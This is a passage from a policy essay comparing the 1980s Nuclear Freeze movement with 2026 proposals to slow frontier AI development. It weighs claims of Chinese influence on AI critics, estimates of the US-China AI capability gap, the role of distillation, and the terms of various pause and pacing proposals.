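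Boland also asked the FBI for a report, which it completed in March 1983. The bureau found that the Soviet Union had increased its efforts to exploit the peace movement over the previous two years and had some influence there. But the bureau did not believe that Soviet agents dominated or controlled the Freeze. The evidence from both sides still fits these findings. The KGB tried hard to influence the American movement and had some people inside it, but nobody has shown that the KGB changed what the Freeze asked for or how many Americans voted for it.

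### The accusation against AI critics

Trump was posting about China's happiness before Amodei's essay appeared. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that China "could not be happier" about American opposition to data centres (Christoph 2026, *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics*). On 14 September, two days after the essay was published, he extended the charge to critics of AI. According to Republic World, the post about a "SICK conspiracy" also accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The word "conspiracy" implies secret direction, but Trump said of China only that it was happy.

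Even that is doubtful in Amodei's case. Republic World reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, criticised his call for a slowdown. The criticism may not reflect Beijing's private view, but Beijing had an obvious reason to dislike his plan, because Amodei also wanted to deny China advanced chips.

Trump's post treats local opposition to data centres and the campaigns for an AI pause as one movement. Most people who oppose a data centre near their homes complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and may not fear that AI will escape human control. Nearly all the published evidence of Chinese activity concerns this local opposition rather than the pause campaigns.

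China-linked operatives have tried to influence the debate over data centers. In June 2026 OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users had asked for comic strips about electricity prices and the power grid. Accounts on X that were probably fake had posted the images with links to genuine news stories, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* reports that OpenAI traced the operation to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments and said that its reach was minimal. In August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) notes that only about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy.

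Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, checked part of X's claim. He searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January, by accounts that had posted two or three times each. At least 59 of the accounts had never had any contact with a real user. He said, roughly, that you can't move an oil tanker with a rowing boat (Infobae, *X anuncia que desmanteló red de bots chinos*, 2026). He did not examine all 200 accounts, but DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at Stanford, says in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that his result fits most Chinese operations of the past seven years. Her rule is that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact, and O'Malley drew the same distinction about the New York rally.

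The companies behind these disclosures have an interest in the matter, since both OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, depend on data centres. That interest is a reason to be careful with their claims about who ran the accounts, but it makes OpenAI's statement that the campaign had little effect more believable, because a larger threat would have suited the company better.

Republicans in Congress have also alleged that foreign money supports the opposition. In June three chairmen on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the President's science advisers for information (*Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries' Efforts*). They relied on reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power the Future, which campaigns for fossil fuels. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese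 psyop* describes some of their evidence. Power the Future found similar wording about water, electricity and bills in campaign material in Virginia, Wisconsin and Georgia, and thought it too similar to be a coincidence. But data centres raise the same complaints in most places, and local groups copy one another. TechRadar also reports that 55 per cent of the politicians who had publicly opposed data centre projects were Republicans, according to a research group whose figures Power the Future uses.

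The Bitcoin Policy Institute's evidence relates more directly to the fear of AI. The institute cites a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol with two Chinese scholars, and calls the fact that the panel took place "itself telling". Barron had treated the presence of the two Soviet guests at the Freeze's conference in much the same way. In both cases the organisers invited the guests openly, and anyone who wants an agreement with a rival has to find out what people in the rival country think.

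The most specific allegation came on 22 September. Jason Smith, who chairs the House tax-writing committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, asked the Treasury and the tax service to investigate groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire who lives in Shanghai. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), which summarises their letter, says that a network tied to Singham moved $278 million into American advocacy groups through shell companies and an anonymous fund. It also cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute's finding that a small socialist party took part in 21 campaigns against data centres, which contributed to ten local or state moratoria and affected nearly $24 billion of planned investment.

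If investigators confirm the payments, they would be better evidence than anything Reagan produced in 1982. But the $278 million went to advocacy groups in general, so it doesn't show how much, if any, went to work on data centres. Even if a party took part in a campaign, the campaign might have succeeded without it. Smith said that the opposition was "not an organic grassroots movement", but an early August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, cited by Axios, found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. The lawmakers' phrase in the headline of Nomani and Mizell (2026), *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, fits the evidence better because it implies that opposition already existed. When the first letter went out in June, no federal agency had verified the claims of Chinese influence, according to The Western Journal's *Congressmen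 Allege 'Foreign Influence Campaigns' Are Behind Data Center Revolt*.

### What the answers cost

Expelling members was the most damaging response to the charge. SANE lost the goodwill of its New York chapters, and the expulsions suggested that Dodd had been right to investigate. Expulsion would make more sense if a group found a member secretly taking instructions from abroad, because it would remove a real influence.

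Women Strike for Peace lost very little by using ridicule, but ridicule works only when the accuser looks foolish. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant, tried it on behalf of data centre opponents in the August Axios article. If the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York agree on something, he said, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop". The joke is also an argument, because foreign direction does not easily explain support from both parties. Such a joke would not help a group that was found to have foreign money in its accounts.

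A group can answer a claim of control by disclosing its funding, which outsiders can check. Three groups that the House committees link to Singham refused requests for documents, and subpoenas followed in July. A refusal doesn't show where the money came from, and Pauling had good reasons for his, but it leaves the accusation unanswered. Disclosure can also expose donors to harassment, and the Freeze's openness about its Soviet guests gave Barron material for his article.

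A campaign can also decline to discuss foreign influence and return to its own case. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that opposes data centres, responded to the June letter by talking about household bills, drought and pollution to the Daily Caller News Foundation, whose article The Western Journal carried. This approach suits a complaint that residents can confirm from their own bills. Campaigners who warn of losing control of AI have no such evidence and depend more on public trust.

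The remaining answer was to criticise both governments. Cousins wrote this into SANE's rules, which barred anyone who was not free to judge other countries by the standards they applied to the United States. European Nuclear Disarmament and the Freeze also made demands on both superpowers. A movement under Moscow's control would have found this difficult, so it was a strong answer to that charge. But publicising the rival's misconduct also gives listeners more reason to doubt that the rival would keep an agreement.

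## Who is ahead, and what a slowdown would cost

The argument against restraint assumes that the rival is racing and that restraint would give up the lead. Later evidence can disprove these premises, as it disproved the missile gap that Americans feared from 1957 to 1961.

### The missile gap

The rocket that launched Sputnik in October 1957 could also carry a warhead to America. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after deploying its first, and 500 within two or three years. Senator John F. Kennedy raised the issue in 1958, and in the 1960 presidential campaign blamed the Republicans for letting America fall behind.

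The agencies had estimated what Soviet factories could build, because they could not see what the Soviet Union had deployed. U-2 spy planes photographed part of the country and found almost no missile bases, but there might have been bases in the areas they had not photographed. Air Force analysts, whose service wanted more missiles, kept to the highest estimates. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, but he could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights. Khrushchev had very few missiles, but he encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages.

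In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, based on photographs from the new Corona satellites. Historians now think there were fewer. The United States already had several dozen missiles, a much larger bomber force and the first submarines armed with Polaris missiles, so the real gap was in its favour. Kennedy's government still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began a large build-up, partly to catch up.

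### Parity or Soviet superiority

By 1982 the American and Soviet governments could count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Reagan and the Freeze's supporters disagreed mainly about which of those counts mattered.

The Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, many of them larger, while the United States had more warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers. White House papers in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze* list Soviet advantages in land-based missiles, submarine missiles, delivery vehicles, megatonnage and destructive power, but not in warheads. Reagan's claim that the Soviets had a "definite margin of superiority" and Forsberg's claim of parity could therefore both start from accurate figures.

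The comparison changed again if one counted only the weapons that would survive a surprise attack. According to the same papers, 22 per cent of American strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, about half on submarines and 28 per cent on bombers. The Soviet Union had 72 per cent on land-based missiles and only 20 per cent on submarines. Reagan's officials worried that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the American silos, which were fixed targets, but submarines at sea were hard to find. With equal numbers of warheads overall, America would still have had two and a half times as many on submarines, and it kept a larger share of its submarines at sea. Soviet research into hunting submarines had not yet produced a breakthrough, according to the papers.

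The White House also found that 77 per cent of American warheads were on launchers at least 15 years old, while 70 per cent of Soviet warheads were on launchers less than five years old. For submarine missiles, however, the launcher is the submarine itself, and according to another page in the file, the navy had refitted 31 old submarines with newer Poseidon missiles and was giving 12 of them the still newer Trident. In Europe, the officials counted 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles, with 1,200 warheads, against none. This comparison covered only land-based missiles, so it left out American aircraft and submarines as well as British and French nuclear weapons.

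Later evidence weakened Reagan's claim. In April 1983 a commission he had appointed, led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, agreed that the silos were vulnerable but found that the Soviet Union could not catch both the missiles in them and the bombers by surprise. Missiles from submarines near the American coast would reach the bomber bases well before missiles from Soviet territory reached the silos. If the Soviet Union fired both at once, America would have about 15 minutes after the first explosions to launch its land-based missiles. If it timed both to land together, most of the bombers on alert would have time to take off. The CIA also concluded in 1983 that Soviet spending on weapons had barely grown since 1976, and in 1985 it lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the missiles that threatened the silos.

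Reagan was right that the Soviet Union led in several kinds of weapon, but the Freeze's supporters were nearer the truth about the overall balance, since neither side had an advantage it could use. His officials had a better case about the future. Most American missile submarines would wear out in the early 1990s, and a freeze would have banned new ones while letting the Soviet Union keep improving its air defences and its ability to hunt submarines. A freeze that allowed one-for-one replacement could have met this objection, but inspectors would then have had to tell replacements from improvements.

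### How far behind China is

AI researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and checks how much earlier American models reached the level of the best Chinese ones. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

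The average gap over several years is more reliable than any single comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was seven and a half months older. But the low end of Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek's score matches an American model ten months older, and the high end matches one less than five months older.

Some forecasts of a Chinese catch-up have already proved wrong on this measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year. At the end of the year, the best Chinese models in Epoch's table scored about 145 and the best American one scored 154.

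NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute measured skill at cyber tasks, so its figures may not match an index of general ability. When Kimi K3, the next leading Chinese model, appeared in July, its maker Moonshot claimed that it equaled the best American models. Chris McGuire, in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), cites a joint American and British assessment that put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

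Estimates of the gap also depend on whether the test questions are public. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese companies may be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also uses private tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that the centre may have a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap was roughly constant.

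Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). The Next Web (2026) gives the underlying figures from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The difference is 2.7 per cent, but that percentage means little because Arena's ratings, like those of chess players, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6 per cent, though the models would be the same. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, voters would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. The votes measure which answers people prefer, and people can find two models equally pleasant to use even when one is much better at long research or programming tasks.

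American officials have described this lead as both large and fragile. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The two statements are consistent only if a gap of a few months matters a great deal.

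### How much of China's progress depends on America

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It starts from Epoch's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. The gap may be closer to nine months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

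The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated from past growth in capabilities that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage would add a little over three months to the lead.

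Distillation explains most of the difference between the expected and the measured gap. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of the expected 13-month gap. The remaining 6.5 months is close to what Epoch measured.

The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and the 13-month figure is an extrapolation. An earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that a compute advantage of only tenfold is worth one to two years. If two years were right, China would have gained far more from something other than distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives an estimate closer to IFP's. In the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, he says that a gap of three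 to six months could almost double without distillation.

The method works because much of the cost of a new model now lies in reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. A follower can skip many of the trials by training on the leader's answers. According to the Hindustan Times article, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. However, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as routine data processing, and the effect of an earlier set of campaigns that Anthropic disclosed as "very mixed". Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of its design.

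ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following at a little more than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies can also buy training data cheaply a few months after the Americans paid full price, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. The newsletter compares them to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save effort.

### The cost in months

Suppose the United States has a lead of seven months and works at half speed for a year. It makes as much progress as it used to in six months. If China continues at full speed, it makes twelve months' progress and ends up one month behind. If half of China's pace depends on America's, China slows to three quarters of its old speed, makes nine months' progress and ends up four months behind.

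Let *t* be the length of the slowdown in months, *s* the fraction of its normal speed that the United States keeps, and *d* the share of China's pace that depends on America's. The remaining American lead, in months, is 7 − *t*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*). The table shows this lead for several slowdowns. A negative number means China leads.

| American slowdown | Lead left if none of China's pace depends on America | Lead left if half of it does |
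|---|---|---|
| **Three-quarter speed for 12 months** | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| **Half speed for 12 months, or a full stop for 6** | 1 month | 4 months |
| **Half speed for 24 months, or a full stop for 12** | −5 months | 1 month |

A six-month pause would therefore preserve a small American lead even if China did not slow down at all, but a year's pause would do so only if more than about 42 per cent of China's pace depended on America's. These calculations support Amodei's limited slowdown over an open-ended halt by America alone.

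The one-half in the example fits IFP's estimate only if distillation always halves the lead America would otherwise have. After a year at half speed, the lead without distillation would be 7 months instead of 13, and distillation would cut it to 3.5. But if distillation always shortens the lead by 6.5 months, only half a month would remain. The proportional version is more plausible, because a follower has less to learn from a leader who is barely ahead. Nobody has tested it, though, because the United States has never slowed down while China kept going.

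A limit on compute might reduce the American lead by less than the table implies. If American companies gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, which on IFP's scale would shorten their underlying lead by just over three months. If distillation lets Chinese companies make up half of the underlying lead, the measured gap would shrink by less than two months.

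ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies hold finished models for an extra six months of safety tests before release. Chinese companies would wait six months longer for something to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. Because American capabilities would keep advancing inside the companies, the delay would not reduce the danger from models in internal use.

Ordinary safety regulation would reduce the US lead much less than any of this. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the laws California and New York were considering in 2025, which mainly required companies to test for severe dangers and publish their safety policies, would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. That would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, a loss of about three days on IFP's scale. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold, and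 the essay criticises Sacks for supporting those sales while citing competition with China as a reason to oppose safety rules.

The United States can also slow China directly. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has restricted the overseas data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Rented capacity makes up nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next model is already late and that Moonshot's major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts a gap of up to nine months. If the gap reaches nine months, every figure in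 the table rises by two.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Some rivals may be less than seven months behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. With a four-month lead, a year at half speed would leave America two months behind a rival that kept its full pace and one month ahead of a rival that owed half its progress to America's. Chinese companies can also build on one another's published models, so each needs American models less than the national average suggests.

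Theft would change the result more abruptly, because a spy who stole the weights of the best American model, the numbers that make it work, would bring China level overnight. The United States could use its larger supply of compute to rebuild its lead if it were working at full speed, but might not be able to at half speed. A slowdown would leave less to steal, though, and American companies could use the time to improve their security. California's law, which Astral Codex Ten calls the strictest on AI cybersecurity, already requires large developers to report how they protect their weights.

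Chinese companies might also make up for their lack of chips with better software. Brookings points out that efficiency is central to their research because they have so little compute, and some of this work has produced models that are much cheaper to run. Epoch AI gives examples of how quickly small groups can follow a breakthrough. A team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months, and several laboratories matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less compute. But Epoch doubts that better software is enough to close the gap, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and can also adopt Chinese improvements. In both of Epoch's examples the followers depended on a leader, which supports the idea that China would slow down if America did.

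The most serious objection is that AI may soon speed up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought in which automated research makes any lead grow faster and faster, until nobody can catch up. Suppose that automation doubles a country's speed once its models are good enough. If America reaches that point seven months before China, it makes as much progress in those seven months as it would have made in 14 at the old speed. If a slowdown has cut its lead to one month, it gains only two months' worth. If China gets there first, China has the advantage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries about distillation because it could bring Chinese companies close to the threshold when position matters most. MiniMax, a Chinese company, already claims that one of its models helped to train itself.

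This objection is strongest against a slowdown just before the threshold. A slowdown that restricted automated research could delay the threshold, at least in America, and would do so when people are most likely to lose control. The objection also makes the forecast harder. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes two measures of a lead, which are how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Nearly all the estimates above use the first measure, which is easier to estimate. If Chinese research speeds up, the second could be much smaller than the first.

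### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Some researchers argue that the United States has invented its Chinese rival in the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to companies that wanted government contracts, investment or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

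The Chinese government's published plans give this view some support. Its AI+ Initiative, the main national strategy, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's chips into one project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI at scale. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

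The head of Alibaba has said that AGI is his company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu say they want to build it too. According to Just Security, US intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that China almost certainly has a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. China could reach that goal through exports, robots and cheap open models without building superintelligence, so the judgement is stronger evidence that China is competing in AI than that it is racing to superintelligence.

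Estimates of AI spending conflict. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. The Stanford index found more than 20 times as much private investment in America as in China, but warned that this probably understates the Chinese total because so much of the money comes from the state. Wang's figure looks unlikely even with a generous allowance for state funding. Scale AI sold AI to the Pentagon, so it had the same kind of interest in a large estimate as the Air Force had in the 1950s.

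The evidence fits what Astral Codex Ten calls a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag in the best models, copies what it can, works to make its own chips and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. The essay claims that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, but names Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as an exception. But a secret programme would not appear in the government's public plans. Public statements can be a poor guide, as the United States found with Soviet missiles, though in that case the Soviet Union was pretending to be stronger than it was.

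As a fast follower, China could reach superintelligence soon after the leader even without seeking it, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's call for pacing. But Chinese regulators have slowed their own companies before. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while officials wrote rules for generative AI. The officials were mainly concerned about political content, so the delay is weak evidence of what they would do about loss of control, but it shows that Beijing will accept some delay to control the technology.

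If China is following the United States, the United States would lose less by slowing down than the adversary argument implies, at least until the two countries are nearly level. At that point Chinese companies would have to choose between slowing down and paying for the expensive experiments themselves. Rendall and his co-authors fear that American talk of a race could push Beijing towards racing before then. Kennedy's missile build-up is an example of how that can happen, since a real Soviet build-up followed it.

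## Proposals for mutual restraint and whether they answered the charge

Randall Forsberg designed the Nuclear Freeze to withstand the adversary argument. In December 1979 she addressed Mobilization for Survival, a coalition of anti-nuclear groups that wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she advised the groups to ask both superpowers to stop. If the groups did so, she said, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

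Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" extended the mutual halt to "missiles and new aircraft designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons", in the wording the Heritage Foundation reprinted. America would stop only if the Soviet Union did, so a voter could doubt Moscow's intentions and still support the proposal. Forsberg also wanted to stop soon because the next generation of missiles would be better at destroying the other side's weapons before launch, which she thought would upset the existing balance and make nuclear war more likely in a crisis.

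The campaign never published an authoritative text of the agreement it wanted. The closest was Forsberg's November 1982 article in *Scientific American*, which the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* summarises. It proposed that both countries stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons and give up modernisation, but they could repair existing weapons and replace worn-out ones with others of the same type. A new submarine could replace an old one if it carried existing missiles. This addressed the White House's complaint that a freeze would leave American submarines to wear out. Forsberg's version did not restrict air defences or submarine hunting, because the Freeze's supporters saw no serious threat from either.

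### The Freeze in Congress

On 10 March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" and then pursue major reductions. Forsberg had asked the superpowers to adopt a freeze, whereas the resolution made it an objective for negotiators, who would have to agree on a date and a method. This looser wording was easier to support, but it left the hardest questions for later.

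Senators Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, introduced a rival resolution on 30 March, and Reagan endorsed it the next day. It too called for a mutual and verifiable freeze, but only after both sides had cut their forces to an equal and much lower level. Jackson and Warner considered the existing balance unequal and dangerous. Until the reductions were made, the United States could keep building the weapons Reagan wanted. The two camps disagreed about whether the freeze or the reductions should come first.

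The House chose between the two approaches on 5 August. Clement Zablocki of Wisconsin and Jonathan Bingham of New York had sponsored a version of the Freeze that also urged approval of SALT II. After heavy lobbying by the White House, members voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a text that put reductions first.

The Freeze's supporters tried again after the November elections, in which they claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a resolution that still put the freeze before reductions, so they claimed victory. Their opponents did too, because weeks of amendments had changed the meaning of the text. Under one amendment, the freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a set period. Another called for a vigorous programme of research and safety improvements to keep American forces from falling below the Soviet level.

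A clause near the beginning was just as useful to opponents. It made the negotiators' objectives "consistent with the maintenance of essential equivalence" between the two arsenals. Members who agreed with Forsberg could read this as a description of parity, while those who agreed with Reagan could reply that equivalence did not yet exist and that America had to build more weapons to reach it.

The House version improved the design in one way from a sceptic's point of view, by covering air defences against nuclear bombers and any system that threatened missile submarines, both of which Forsberg had left out. But these systems were harder to define and monitor than missiles, so critics could now argue that the agreement would take even longer to negotiate.

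### Britain's unilateralists

The Labour Party fought the 1983 general election on much of the unilateralist programme of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), of which its leader, Michael Foot, was a founding member. Labour promised in its manifesto to cancel the purchase of Trident missiles, refuse American cruise missiles and carry out a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament. It also promised to include Polaris, Britain's existing submarine missiles, in negotiations, but its leaders disagreed about what the non-nuclear policy meant for them. James Callaghan, a former Labour prime minister, said during the election campaign that Britain should not give up Polaris unilaterally.

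British unilateralists could reasonably answer the claim that they would upset the balance of forces by pointing out that Britain had 64 Polaris missiles, while the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads between them. It was harder to explain why the Soviet Union would give anything in exchange for missiles that Britain had already promised to scrap.

Labour won 27.6 per cent of the vote, its lowest share since 1918, and fell from 269 seats to 209. It is hard to say how much of this loss was due to defence policy. Victory in the Falklands war had revived Margaret Thatcher's popularity, and a rival party founded by former Labour ministers took a quarter of the vote in alliance with the Liberals. The Conservatives' share fell slightly. Labour kept a unilateralist policy for the 1987 election, lost again and dropped it in 1989, so its leaders evidently thought it cost them votes. The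 American Democrats, who endorsed the Freeze in July 1982, never had to defend giving up weapons first.

### The terms of the AI proposals

The 2023 letter said its proposed pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the laboratories did not act quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Chinese companies were arguably among the key actors, but the letter did not suggest how to include them.

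PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years, want a treaty. MIRI published the most detailed draft in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. This limit is much stricter than the one in the 2023 letter, which would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI systems, but coalition members would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, and could take coercive measures against a country that went ahead regardless.

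| Proposal | Whom it binds | Does it depend on China? | How others would check | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 letter** | All AI laboratories, voluntarily at first | Only through the phrase "all key actors" | No method given | After at least six months |
| **PauseAI's treaty** | All countries | Yes | An international agency and controls on chips | When developers can build the systems safely and under democratic control |
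| **Superintelligence statement (2025)** | Nobody named | Not mentioned | No method given | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| **MIRI's draft agreement** | Member countries, led by the United States and China | Yes | Registration and monitoring of chips, with inspections | When development can continue without catastrophic risk |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet | It wants an international effort but names no other country | The effort would develop the tools | No slowdown to end |
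| Amodei's plan | Companies in democratic countries first | Not to begin, but the American lead limits how far it goes | Outside evaluators inside each company, plus testing and audits | No date |

Like the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution, the employees' letter leaves the difficult decisions for later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires this because people could sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. The signatories' comments show that the wording allowed people with very different views to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted much more, writing that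 "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race (Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. He thinks a country that paused would have to resume from a worse position. Pacing would let governments speed up or slow down AI development according to how well society is coping. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they do not want.

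Amodei's plan is more specific about its first steps than its last. Anthropic has already committed to admitting outside evaluators and has begun working with some. In his November sequel, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators at other companies too. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and control the pace of frontier development. Coordination with authoritarian governments would follow only "to the extent this is possible".

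The plan would also put pressure on China. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, as well as limits on chips. An earlier Anthropic paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028 made the same case, arguing that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. The Freeze, by contrast, asked the two superpowers to accept the same restrictions.

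### Equal rules, unequal effects

Opponents of the Freeze replied that the same restrictions could affect the two countries unequally. In the decade before 1982, the Soviet Union had deployed three new land-based missiles, new submarines and the Backfire bomber. The United States had not yet deployed its replacements. A freeze would have stopped the MX and Trident II missiles, the B-1 and Stealth bombers, and the new missiles for Europe, where NATO still had no land-based equivalent of the Soviet missiles.

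This was a serious objection, and calling for a mutual freeze could not answer it. Forsberg's supporters had to argue that the weapons America would forgo did not matter, since each side could already destroy the other many times over. They also pointed out that the new American missiles would be accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, and that Moscow would match them. By these arguments, America gained little by finishing its programmes before it stopped.

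Moscow's support for a freeze gave opponents a second argument against it. In February 1981 Brezhnev proposed that both sides stop adding medium-range missiles in Europe while they negotiated, which would have preserved the Soviet advantage there. In June 1982 he told the United Nations that a mutual freeze was "close to the Soviet point of view". On 4 October 1983 the Soviet Union submitted its own proposal for a comprehensive freeze to the General Assembly. It covered testing, new types of weapon and the production of nuclear material for arms, and it promised effective verification. In December, 84 countries voted for it, while the United States and 18 others voted against.

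The Reagan administration dismissed the resolution as propaganda. It may have been, since Moscow could expect Washington to refuse. But a mutual agreement requires the rival's consent, so treating that consent as proof of a trap rules out every possible agreement. Detailed negotiations would have been a better test of Soviet intentions, but they never took place. The proposal attracted little attention in America because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a month earlier.

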